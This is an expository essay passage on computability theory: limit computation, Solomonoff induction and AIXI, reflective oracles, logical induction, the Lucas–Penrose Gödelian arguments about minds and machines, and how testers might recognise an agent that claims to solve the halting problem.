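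To see why limit computation goes no further, suppose that a machine's guesses always settle. If the final guess is "yes", there is a stage after which every guess is "yes", which is a Σ₂ statement. Also, for every stage there is a later one at which the guess is "yes", which is a Π₂ statement. Because the guesses settle, the two statements are true in the same cases.

Conversely, if a question has both forms, then "the answer is yes" and "the answer is no" both have Σ₂ forms, so for whichever is true, some number a passes a test with every b. The machine puts the candidates for a from both answers in a single list, and gives the answer belonging to the earliest candidate that has not yet failed. Every false candidate eventually fails, so the machine settles on a true one.

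The question of whether a program halts on every input has no Σ₂ form, so limit computation cannot answer it. A variant of the halting proof shows this directly. Suppose G is a program whose guesses always settle on the right answer to this question. Let D be a program that, given a number n, runs G on D's own text and halts as soon as G guesses "no" after stage n. (A program can contain instructions for reconstructing its own text.) If G settles on "no", there is a "no" after every stage n, so D halts on every input and G is wrong. If G settles on "yes", it guesses "no" only finitely many times, so D runs forever when n is large, and G is wrong again.

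Putnam pointed out that the limit-computable questions are exactly those an ordinary machine could answer with an oracle for the halting problem. The oracle makes it possible to check, at any stage, whether the current guess is final. One can write a program that continues the guessing and halts if the guess changes, then use the oracle to find out whether this program ever halts. If it never halts, the current guess is final.

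Taking limits of limits gets past the second level. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, showed that repeating Gold's operation a finite number of times yields every function in the hierarchy. But a machine cannot carry out a limit of limits just by running and revising, because each guess in the outer series is the limit of an endless inner series.

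### Red and green states

Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann developed a version of limit computation in which the machine never writes down an answer. In *Non-Classical Turing Machines*, they define a *red-green Turing machine* as an ordinary Turing machine with no halting states, in which every state is either red or green. The result depends on which colour the machine eventually settles on, and they give two rules for reading it.

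| Rule | If the right answer is "yes" | If the right answer is "no" | Questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The machine settles in green | It does anything else, including changing colour forever | Σ₂ |
| Acceptance | The machine settles in green | It settles in red | Those with both a Σ₂ and a Π₂ form |

Both classes are correct. Under the recognition rule, "yes" means that the machine stays green from some stage on, which is a Σ₂ statement. The machine can also handle every Σ₂ question. It tests the candidates for a in turn, staying green while the current candidate keeps passing and turning red briefly each time one fails. If some candidate never fails, the machine eventually stays green. Otherwise, it keeps turning red forever.

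The acceptance rule is Putnam's limit computation with colours in place of written answers. Recognition covers more questions only because it requires less when the answer is "no". The machine may then return to green infinitely often, so it may never settle on the right colour.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen designed these machines as a model of computers that are always on and pass control from one process to another. They found a precedent in Turing's 1936 paper, which mentions "circular" machines, some of which run forever but print only finitely many symbols. Turing had little interest in them because he wanted machines that would print the endless digits of a real number.

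### Is this a new ability?

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen count their machines as hypercomputers and conclude that everyday computing already goes beyond Turing's model. *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis* goes further and treats the thesis as refuted. It notes that *inductive Turing machines*, which also reach their results by revision, drop the requirement that we know when the machine has reached its result.

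A clerk with pencil and paper can carry out every step of a limit computation, and an ordinary program can work out the guess at any given stage. The computation succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right answer, even if the clerk can never tell whether they have. But people also want to know when a procedure has finished, because otherwise the clerk cannot report any guess as the final answer. The Church-Turing thesis is about procedures that do finish, so limit computation is not a counterexample to it.

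It is partly a matter of taste whether to call this "computation", but not whether the machine has a non-algorithmic ability. To give one final answer to each question, the machine needs a rule for when to stop revising. If a program can follow the rule, the machine and the rule together make an ordinary program, which will give wrong answers or none to infinitely many questions about halting. If no program can follow the rule, the rule is what goes beyond effective procedures. The same applies to computers that are always on, because their users act on what is on the screen at a particular time.

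### Kugel's theory of thinking

The computer scientist Peter Kugel thought that limit computation was a good model of the mind. In his 1986 article *Thinking May Be More Than Computing*, he suggested that some thinking is uncomputable in this sense, but that ordinary computers could imitate it if people used them differently.

His best case is induction, the step from examples to a general rule. Suppose a learner sees the terms of a sequence one by one and has to find the rule behind them. If the rule is a primitive recursive function, the learner can list programs for all such functions and, after each new term, choose the first program that fits every term so far. Each wrong program listed before the first correct one fails on some term, so the learner eventually reaches a correct program and never has reason to change again. But no number of further terms proves that the program is correct.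 Scientists are in much the same position with a theory that has passed every test.

The method does not extend to all computable rules, because the list would then have to include programs that never produce an output for some inputs. The learner could wait forever to find out whether one of them fits.

Kugel is right that much thinking consists of revising guesses with no signal that the last one is final. But this doesn't give minds an advantage over machines, because a program can do what the learner does at every step. That conclusion doesn't conflict with Kugel's aim, which was to change how people use computers, not to show that computers are inferior to brains.

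A more damaging objection is that agents have to act before the limit. Putnam noted that someone who always trusts the latest answer will make only finitely many mistakes about a given question. This is valuable when mistakes are easy to correct, as they are for an astronomer revising a catalogue, but less useful to someone making an irreversible choice on a particular day. An agent that waited ten million steps before deciding would say that the five-state busy beaver never halts, although it halts 37 million steps later. No computable rule for how long to wait can prevent this kind of error for every machine.

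The guarantee also applies to each question separately, so an agent that is given a new program every day may eventually be right about each one and still be wrong every day about the newest.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Researchers in *agent foundations*, a branch of AI safety research that studies ideal reasoners mathematically, often work with agents that have a short definition but that no program can reproduce. The oldest example is a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. Imagine feeding a universal machine a program whose bits come from fair coin tosses, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. If the data so far are x, the method gives the next symbol the following probability of being 1:

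M(x1) / M(x)

Each n-bit program has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs have the most influence. After 0101010101, for example, a short program that prints 01 forever outweighs the longer programs that would break the pattern. If the data come from a computable rule, even one that involves chance, the total squared error of the predictions has a finite expected value, which is smaller for simpler rules.

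No program can calculate M exactly, because some programs take an unpredictably long time to print their next symbol. But a machine can approximate M(x) by running all the programs in rotation and adding 2⁻ⁿ to a total whenever the output of an n-bit program first begins with x. It skips programs that extend one already counted. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x). The prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as it converges. Solomonoff's predictions are therefore limit-computable, but nobody can tell how accurate the current estimate is.

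AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends this method to an agent that acts. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter used the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how uncomputable such agents are, and proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable. One obstacle is that when two actions are equally good, the order of their estimated values may keep changing forever, so a program that always reports the action with the higher estimate may never settle on one.

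Leike and Hutter also showed that an agent whose expected reward is within a small amount ε of the best possible can be limit-computable. Such an agent can keep its present choice until another looks clearly better, so ties don't matter. Here, accepting slightly less than the best reward lowers the agent to a level that an ordinary machine can reach by revising its guesses.

### Agents that predict each other

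AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it cannot consider an environment that contains another AIXI. Ideal players of a game face the same difficulty, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described in 1993 as the *grain of truth* problem. Each player should give positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use, but if the others are also ideal reasoners, their strategies depend on what they expect the first player to do.

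Small families of strategies can avoid the problem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, using a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each strategy in the family cooperates until a set round, or forever, but defects for good once anyone has defected. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies has a best reply in the same family. The problem is much harder for a family that contains every computable strategy. If each player tries to predict the other by simulation, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on without end, so neither ever moves.

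A *reflective oracle* avoids this circularity. A machine can query it about any machine, including machines that query the oracle themselves. Given a machine, an input, a symbol and a probability p, the oracle must return "yes" if the machine produces that symbol on that input with probability greater than p, and "no" if the probability is less than p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

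This freedom defeats the argument that ruled out a program that solves the halting problem. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will print 1 with probability greater than one half. It prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no", so any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the machine prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

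If a machine might not print anything, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible symbols so that the total is 1. Its answers about a machine that runs forever therefore look like answers about one that halts, so they don't directly give a solution to the halting problem.

The first proof that reflective oracles exist, in 2015, gave no way to construct one. A year later Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein showed that a limit-computable one exists. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, correct and extend that work. Their main theorem describes limit-computable strategies for players who know neither the game nor each other's strategies. In any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best reply to the others approaches 1 as the game goes on. The players use *Thompson sampling*: they pick a hypothesis at random, with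 probability equal to their current confidence in it, and act for a while as if it were true.

This is an advance on the mathematical problem because it shows that ideal players can hold consistent beliefs about each other using nothing stronger than an oracle for the halting problem. It is much less useful as advice to a player. Wyeth and colleagues point out that a program can approximate their solution arbitrarily closely. But by their definition, limit computation gives an approximation of unknown accuracy, so a real player would have to move without knowing how far the current estimate was from the ideal strategy. Even the ideal strategy becomes nearly optimal only in the long run.

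### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Taylor and three co-authors described the *logical inductor*, an ideal reasoner that an ordinary computer can run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and updates them every day. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, so a probability of 70 per cent is a price of 70 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Each day the algorithm considers a growing but finite number of trading strategies and sets prices at which, taken together, they can make almost no profit. As a result, no strategy that a reasonably fast program can follow will ever make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

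With Solomonoff induction, even a single prediction is the limit of an endless calculation. A logical inductor computes each day's probabilities in finite time and keeps improving them from day to day without end, though the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

If a program halts, the probability the inductor assigns to its halting approaches 1, because a finite record of the run proves that it halts. If the program never halts and the inductor's axioms can prove this, the probability approaches 0. If the program never halts but the axioms cannot prove it, the probability converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The three-line method of writing "never halts" and waiting to see whether the program halts therefore does better in the limit than the more sophisticated inductor, because it always settles on a definite answer.

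But the logical inductor is better at predicting whether programs will halt within a time limit, which matters to an agent with a deadline. Suppose a fast program generates an endless list of programs, none of which ever halts, and f is any computable function. The inductor learns to give a probability close to 0 to the claim that the nth program will halt within f(n) steps. It can learn this long before it could run the programs for that many steps. This brings it no closer to a complete solution of the halting problem.

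### Imaginary machines as tools

Researchers can work with AIXI or reflective oracles without believing that anyone could build them. In *Hypercomputer*, Yudkowsky (2016) thinks it exceptionally unlikely that our physical universe contains a hypercomputer. He uses the term so that researchers can ask what would happen if someone ran an impossible program. This is part of what he calls *unbounded analysis*, the study of what we would know how to do with unlimited computing power.

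Yudkowsky's example is a pair of agents, one with a weak hypercomputer and a strong system of proof, the other with a strong hypercomputer and a weak system of proof. The second agent can predict the first directly, and the first can prove theorems about the second. Yudkowsky imagines these powers only to state clearly what each agent knows about the other, so that the consequences are easy to prove. He does not claim that such a relationship between agents requires impossible powers.

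Studying an imaginary machine is useful when people do not yet know what a good answer would look like. Before anyone could ask how to approximate consistent beliefs between ideal players, someone had to show that such beliefs were possible. But the imaginary machine may remove the hardest part of the problem. A real agent constantly has to decide which calculation to do next and when to stop thinking, which AIXI never has to do.

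## Does human mathematical insight show that such abilities exist?

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program never halts, which nobody could learn by watching it run. If no effective procedure can match their ability to find such proofs, then non-algorithmic abilities already exist, and a highly intelligent agent could presumably have them too. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used a theorem that Gödel proved in 1931 to argue that people do exceed effective procedures.

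### Gödel's theorems

A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a program to check whether a given text is a proof. One example is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if it proves only truths.

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truth unproved. Gödel showed how to construct one, G(F), which amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that such a proof exists, and therefore that G(F) is false, which would make F inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G(F), which means G(F) is true. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent F also cannot prove its own consistency.

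Penrose uses a version about programs, which *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) describes as a variant of the halting proof. Suppose a program A, given a program and an input, stops only if that program never halts on that input. The construction from the halting proof then produces a program that runs forever on its own text, but A never stops when given that program and text, so A does not establish that the program runs forever. Anyone who follows the reasoning knows that it does.

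### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Lucas (1961) concluded in *Minds, machines and Gödel* that minds are essentially different from machines. His argument, which Penrose revived in a 1989 book, is roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the arithmetical truths that a human mathematician can establish.
2. The machine works by fixed rules, so its outputs are the theorems of a formal system F.
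3. If F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), so the machine never produces G(F).
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
5. She can therefore establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts step 1.
6. The same reasoning works for any other machine, so no machine matches her.

Adding the Gödel sentence G(F) to the machine's axioms, an obvious response to the argument, produces a different machine, whose formal system has its own Gödel sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas saw his argument as a scheme for refuting each proposed machine in turn. One thing that a mind can do and the machine cannot is enough to show that they differ, so he did not claim that minds are better than machines at everything.

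Another critic, Boyer, objected that any person's total output is finite, so a machine could reproduce it. Lucas answered that the question is what a living person could still do, not what she will have done by the time she dies. He is right that this is the question, because people could outdo every effective procedure only over an unlimited range of cases.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

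The main objection is to step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, argues that if a sound system did capture our reasoning, we should expect to be able to prove the conditional but not the system's consistency. That inability would not be strange, because the system might be as complex as a brain.

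People have good reasons to believe that simple systems such as Peano arithmetic are consistent, but Lucas's argument requires the mathematician to know that whichever system matches her own reasoning is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows that this could require settling an unsolved problem. His example adds the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic. Georg Kreisel showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a particular program never halts. If the program did halt, Peano arithmetic could prove that it halts by setting out the finished run, and the combined system would contradict itself. So, given that Peano arithmetic is sound, the combined system is consistent exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

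The same construction works for any program. Someone who could always tell whether a formal system was consistent could therefore solve the halting problem. Lucas and Penrose cannot assume that people have this ability, because they are trying to show that such abilities exist.

Lucas also cannot simply assert the Gödel sentence of every machine he meets, because an inconsistent machine's Gödel sentence is false. The sentence is true only if the machine cannot prove it, and an inconsistent machine proves everything. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) goes further, using general theorems to show that Lucas's method would produce an inconsistent arithmetic.

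Putnam raised the problem of consistency with Lucas before the 1961 paper appeared, and Lucas replied to it several times. He said that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would keep its contradictions and eventually assert anything at all. But a hidden contradiction need not have this effect, and a machine could use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. Lucas also suggested that people may have to assume their own consistency in order to think at all, but an assumption that people need may still be false.

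Mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error until 1890. Penrose distinguishes such correctable slips from what mathematicians regard as unassailably true. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that everything they regard as unassailable is true.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to fill the gap in step 4 by arguing that people who reason by the rules of F must be able to see that its axioms are true and its rules valid, since nobody would rely on rules that looked dubious. Chalmers replies that F may look nothing like the systems in a logic textbook. It could be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually answers "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the program itself.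 A mathematician who read them would not recognise them as her own way of thinking, and could not tell whether they were valid.

Feferman considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, because mathematicians find proofs through insight and inspiration, not by searching mechanically through all possible proofs. But he thought Penrose's appeal to Gödel did nothing to support this view. Feferman's description of mathematical work is surely accurate, but some program might still match the results of a method that nobody can write down.

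### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve, or both. By "human mind" he meant an idealised one that does not die, tire or make slips.

Suppose that a machine proves exactly what the idealised mathematician can prove. She proves only truths, so the machine is sound, and by Gödel's theorem there is some true statement that it does not prove. It does not prove the statement's negation either, because the negation is false. The mathematician can therefore never prove or disprove that statement.

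This conclusion is much weaker than Lucas's, because it leaves open whether the mind is a machine. Gödel noted that if it is, it cannot fully understand its own workings and would mistake this inability for a lack of limits. He was convinced, but did not claim to have proved, that the mind is not a machine and that human reason can in principle solve every mathematical problem. If he was right, the idealised mathematician could solve the halting problem and answer every other question in Kleene's arithmetical hierarchy.

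Koellner examines whether anyone could establish more from the same materials. He lets Lucas and Penrose assume an extremely capable mathematician who knows every truth of elementary logic, including truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. She also knows whatever follows from what she knows, everything she knows is true, and whenever she knows something, she knows that she knows it. The logician William Reinhardt showed that assumptions like these, together with standard principles of arithmetic and truth, imply Gödel's disjunction. He and Timothy Carlson also established which claims about machines are compatible with these assumptions.

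| Claim | Compatible with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the mathematician can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| She knows that some machine does | Yes (Carlson) |
| She knows of one particular machine that it does | No (Reinhardt) |

Under these assumptions, then, people could be machines and even know it, provided they do not know which machines they are. Lucas's reasoning supports only the "no" in the last row. Koellner thinks the assumptions cover everything Lucas and the early Penrose explicitly relied on, so anyone defending their argument needs a further premise.

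Some philosophers doubt that even the disjunction is a clear claim about actual minds. Feferman quotes George Boolos's remark that it is not obvious what it means to say that a mind is a Turing machine. Claiming only that some machine could *represent* a mind leaves open how it would do so.

### Penrose's second argument

Gödel hoped that a solution to the paradoxes about truth and other concepts that apply to themselves would one day yield a proof that the mind is not a machine. Penrose's 1994 book contains a second argument, which depends on such concepts but not on the claim that people can tell whether F is sound by examining it. Penrose (1996) restated this argument in reply to his critics, roughly as follows.

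1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures every method of proof available to me.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". It is sound too, because adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound.
3. It follows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true and that F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, and F′ should be able to derive whatever I can derive from that assumption.
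5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers considers this argument much better than the first but thinks it is wrong about which assumption leads to the contradiction. He adapts a result by the logician Martin Löb to show that a thinker who is certain of her own consistency runs into a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. The contradiction arises from the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If she believed it, she would believe that she did not believe it while knowing that she did, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. She can work this out, and she is certain that she is consistent, so she concludes that she does not believe the sentence. But that is what the sentence says, so now she believes it.

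Penrose answered that the contradiction arises only if the thinker is allowed to hold beliefs about anything. He restricted her final assertions to statements that a particular program never halts. An oracle that asserted all and only the true statements of this kind could trust its own assertions without paradox.

The restriction removes the paradox, but the argument still fails. Step 4 also relies on conditional claims such as "if I am F, this program never halts", and the thinker has to trust those as well. A robot that ran on F could go through the same five steps and wrongly conclude that it did not run on F, so something in its reasoning would be unsound. Penrose would say that human reasoning is sound and the robot's is not, but the five steps do not establish this.

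Corradini and Galvan (2024) also find that the greatest difficulties come from Penrose's use of a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth itself, which is how paradoxes such as "this sentence is false" arise. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, reconstructs the argument in a system called DTK, which allows such statements but avoids the paradoxes. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid there, and neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted in the system. Koellner gives reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth would not help Penrose. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps that Koellner rejects, by interpreting their formulas as statements of arithmetic, but still finds the argument partly inconclusive, so Gödel's hope has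 not yet been fulfilled.

### Adding unprovable truths again and again

Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic will presumably accept that it is consistent, and can add this as a new axiom. The enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency, so they can add that too, and so on. Perhaps the non-algorithmic part of mathematics is the ability to continue this process forever. Turing studied the process in the 1939 paper that introduced oracles, and called the resulting systems *ordinal logics*.

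Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom "T₀ is consistent", and so on. The system T_ω combines all the finite stages. It is also incomplete, so T_ω₊₁ adds the axiom "T_ω is consistent". The *ordinals*, which number these stages, start with 0, 1, 2 and continue past all the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal is ω.

A program can carry out all the stages so far. But the axiom "T_ω is consistent" is a finite text that has to refer to infinitely many earlier systems. It can do this by including a program that lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Such a text is a *notation* for an ordinal, and each infinite ordinal that a program can describe in this way has infinitely many notations.

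Turing proved that for every program that never halts, some notation for the ordinal ω + 1 leads to a system that proves it never halts. His proof also shows why this doesn't mean that we could identify every non-halting program soon after the first infinite stage.

1. Take any program P that in fact never halts, and write a program L that lists systems.
2. L lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on for as long as P keeps running. Let U be the system that combines everything L lists. If P ever halts, L is to list "U with the axiom that U is consistent" as its next system. (L can refer to U because a program can reconstruct its own text.)
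3. If P halted, U would therefore include the axiom that U is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, U would then be inconsistent.
4. So if U is consistent, P never halts. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional.
5. The next stage adds the axiom "U is consistent", so it proves that P never halts.

The proof at stage ω + 1 is correct because P never halts and L therefore lists the right systems. If P did halt, L would not be a genuine notation for ω, and the new axiom would be false. To trust the proof, the mathematician has to know that L is genuine, which requires already knowing that P never halts. The infinite sequence of new axioms therefore does not help her find out whether P halts.

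The uncomputable part of the process is therefore recognising which texts are genuine notations. No program can do this in every case, and the task is harder than every question in the arithmetical hierarchy. Turing described this as the step where the mathematician needs intuition, while the other steps are mechanical.

Adding consistency statements is not enough to prove every true statement of the form "this program halts on every input". In 1962 Feferman proved a much stronger result by replacing the consistency statements with the principle that, for any property of numbers, if the system can prove of each number separately that it has the property, then every number has it. He showed that adding this principle repeatedly, along suitable notations, lets one prove every truth of arithmetic. But the mathematician must still choose the right notations. Feferman confirms Penrose's own statement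 that no algorithm laid down in advance can carry out the process for all the ordinals that programs can describe.

A person who could always recognise a genuine notation would have a non-algorithmic ability. Mathematicians recognise many notations as genuine, but they do so by proof, and each proof can be carried out in some formal system. Chalmers suggests that someone might soundly use a complicated rule for continuing the process without being able to see that the rule was valid. Her progress would then look inexhaustible to her, although a program could match it.

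### An argument from busy beavers

In 2006, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues offered a different argument, based on the busy beaver problem. They used the function that counts the 1s a machine leaves on its tape, whereas S(n) counts its steps, but the argument is the same for both. People had worked out the first four values. The crucial premise is that if people can determine one value, they can eventually determine the next. People could then determine every value, which no Turing machine can do. Bringsjord and his colleagues presented the argument as formidable, but not as a conclusive proof.

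People know S(1), so if finding any value eventually lets them find the next, they can find every value. Conversely, if they can find every value, they can find the one after any given value. Given S(1), the premise is therefore equivalent to the conclusion, so the argument is only as strong as the independent evidence for the premise.

The fifth value, which was still unproved in 2006, provides a test. Mathematicians proved it in 2024, as the premise predicts, using deciders and a computer-checked proof. However, a program that searched through all such proofs in order would eventually have found the same one. The mathematicians' ingenuity saved an enormous amount of searching, but an effective procedure could also have found the answer.

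No fixed formal system, including standard set theory, can correctly settle all the later values. To settle them all, people would have to keep finding true new axioms forever, in a way that no program could match. Gödel conjectured that the mind can do this, and it may be possible, but the five known values provide almost no evidence for it.

### What would follow if minds did exceed Turing machines?

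Penrose thinks that such abilities exist, and he wants a physical explanation for them. He suggests that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells, and that understanding these processes will require new, uncomputable physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stanley Klein's objection that the brain is too warm and floppy for quantum effects to have much influence on whether nerve cells fire. Even an uncomputable law would not be enough for people to settle halting questions reliably, because the process in their brains would also have to produce right answers, not just unpredictable ones.

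In 2025 the physicists Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino applied a similar argument to the whole universe. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system whose axioms generate space and time. Such a system leaves some truths unproved, by Gödel's theorem, and they conclude that only "non-algorithmic understanding" can grasp these truths. They also conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation, since every simulation is algorithmic.

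Conway's Game of Life is a counterexample to this inference. A computer can work out any finite pattern's future for any number of steps, yet no program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. So an algorithm can generate everything that happens in a world even if no algorithm can answer every question about it. Incompleteness limits what one can prove about such a world, but it doesn't prevent anyone from simulating it. Faizal and his colleagues add to their theory a notion of truth that no program can capture. That notion specifies which answers are right, but it doesn't show that anyone has access to them.

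In 2012, Bringsjord, with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, used the possibility of uncomputable minds in a different way, to challenge the prediction that machines will eventually reach human-level intelligence and then go far beyond it. Suppose that people are more powerful than Turing machines, for example because they are infinite time Turing machines, and that artificial intelligence uses only ordinary computation and is created by a computable process. Then artificial intelligence can never match people. Since these suppositions are consistent with one another, the three conclude that it is not certain that human-level machines will ever exist.

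The conditional is correct, and it needs only its first two suppositions. If people can compute more than the computable functions and a machine cannot, the machine will fall short of them no matter who or what built it. But the conditional shows only that the prediction is uncertain, which hardly anyone would deny. Nobody has given good evidence for the first supposition, that people can compute more. A brain of fixed size has finitely many distinguishable configurations, and nobody has ever observed a person finish infinitely many steps of thought.

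Michael Anissimov, a writer on the future of technology, made a similar objection in a published reply. He argued that simplicity and decades of research in cognitive science favour viewing the brain as a massively parallel Turing machine. He also compared belief in uncomputable minds with older beliefs that set people apart from nature, such as belief in an immaterial soul that animates the body. This comparison gives a reason to be suspicious of the belief but does not refute it. Anissimov further argued that intelligence consists of algorithms, so by the Church–Turing thesis a Turing machine can compute it. Given the thesis, the conclusion does follow if intelligence consists entirely of algorithms, but that was the point in dispute.

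*Will AI Succeed?* puts the burden of proof on those who claim that some part of thinking is uncomputable. It argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove this claim, and that no such argument has won general acceptance as the halting proof has. This is a good reason not to treat uncomputable thinking as an established barrier to machine intelligence, but it leaves open whether all thinking is computable.

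Chalmers replied differently in a 2010 essay on superintelligence, pointing out that a machine that surpasses people need not be a computer. Penrose himself holds that the brain is a physical mechanism that exploits non-algorithmic quantum processes. If he is right, engineers might build artificial systems that exploit the same processes. Bringsjord's second supposition would then be false, and a greater mind could share whatever non-algorithmic ability people had.

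## How could anyone recognise an agent with such an ability?

If engineers built a machine around uncomputable physics, they would still have to find out whether it worked. Suppose an agent claims to solve the halting problem. Testers give it a program and an input, and within an hour it answers "halts" or "never halts". The testers have only ordinary computers and mathematics, and the agent cannot explain how it gets its answers.

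### Checking one answer

If the agent answers "halts" and adds that the program stops at step 47,176,870, the testers can check by running the program that far. But some six-state Turing machines halt only after a number of steps too long to write out in digits, and a computer that had carried out a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10³⁵. People have proved that these machines halt by using formulas that cover enormous numbers of steps at once.

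Watching a program run can refute a "never halts" answer but cannot confirm it, so the testers need a proof. The agent might supply one, and a program such as Coq could check it. However, no consistent formal system proves every true answer of this kind. An agent with the ability would therefore sometimes give correct answers that have no proof in the testers' system.

Even when the agent answers that a program halts, the testers cannot calculate in advance how long a proof they might have to read. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, prove that a computable limit on the proof's length would make the halting problem solvable, just as a computable limit on running times would.

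### Choosing the questions

One wrong answer is enough to refute the agent's claim, so Leitsch and colleagues suggest testing the agent on some programs known to halt and some known to run forever. The test needs both kinds because an agent could otherwise pass by always answering "never halts". That answer would have been right for all thirteen of the five-state machines that needed individual proofs, since every one of them runs forever.

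Testers can also look for questions that are easy to set and mark but hard to answer. For example, a tester secretly chooses two 500-digit primes and multiplies them. She writes a program that finds the product's smallest factor above 1, then halts if that factor leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and loops forever otherwise. She knows whether it will halt because she knows the factors. An agent that guessed would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ of getting a hundred such questions right, so one that succeeded would almost certainly have a fast way to factorise numbers. But Shor's quantum algorithm also factorises numbers quickly, and it computes nothing uncomputable.

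A test with known answers cannot distinguish a non-algorithmic ability from a computable one. If the testers know whether a program will stop, they have either watched it stop or found a proof, and an ordinary computer could eventually have done the same by trying every possible proof in order. Only an unlimited range of questions could distinguish the two abilities, and it would have to include some whose answers the testers cannot prove. For those questions, they would have nothing to compare the agent's answers with.

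### What a long record of success would show

Suppose the agent answers a thousand hard questions, and every answer that people later check is right. Any finite list of answers is computable, so some ordinary program would have given the same answers. But that program might not fit inside the agent or finish in the time the agent had.

The agent might be looking up its answers in a stored table. Testers could guard against this by sealing the agent off before they choose test programs from all those of up to 200 bits. A complete table would then need about 3 × 10⁶⁰ answers, far more than could be stored in the roughly 10³¹ bits that Lloyd's limit allows for a litre of matter.

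The agent could instead store only the number of these programs that halt, which takes 201 bits, but it would then have to wait for the slowest of those to finish. In a suitable programming language, 200 bits is more than enough for the rule table of a six-state machine, so the wait would be at least as long as the six-state record. An agent that answers within an hour cannot be using this method.

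Testers would find it much harder to rule out that the agent is a superb but computable mathematician. Suppose a computable agent could find any proof in standard set theory up to some enormous length, and answered "never halts" whenever it found no proof that a program halts. It would be right in every case that the testers could settle with a proof of that length or less, so they could not distinguish it from an agent that solves the halting problem. Such an ability would still be astonishing, because a blind search through all texts of only 1,000 symbols would take far longer than the age of the universe. Fast, correct answers would therefore be strong evidence that the agent is not using any method people know how to carry out, but only weak evidence that its ability is uncomputable.

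Leitsch and colleagues distinguish a *strong hypercomputer*, which gives the values of an uncomputable function, from a *weak* one, which gives the values of a computable function faster than any Turing machine could. They suggest comparing the agent's answering times with the complexity of the proofs that people already have. If the agent took no longer over programs with complicated proofs, its behaviour would at least look different from that of a proof-finding program. This would be only suggestive, because the agent might know simpler proofs than people do. No finite record could establish even that the agent is a weak hypercomputer, because that depends on how its answering time grows as questions get longer without limit.

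### Can experiments settle the matter?

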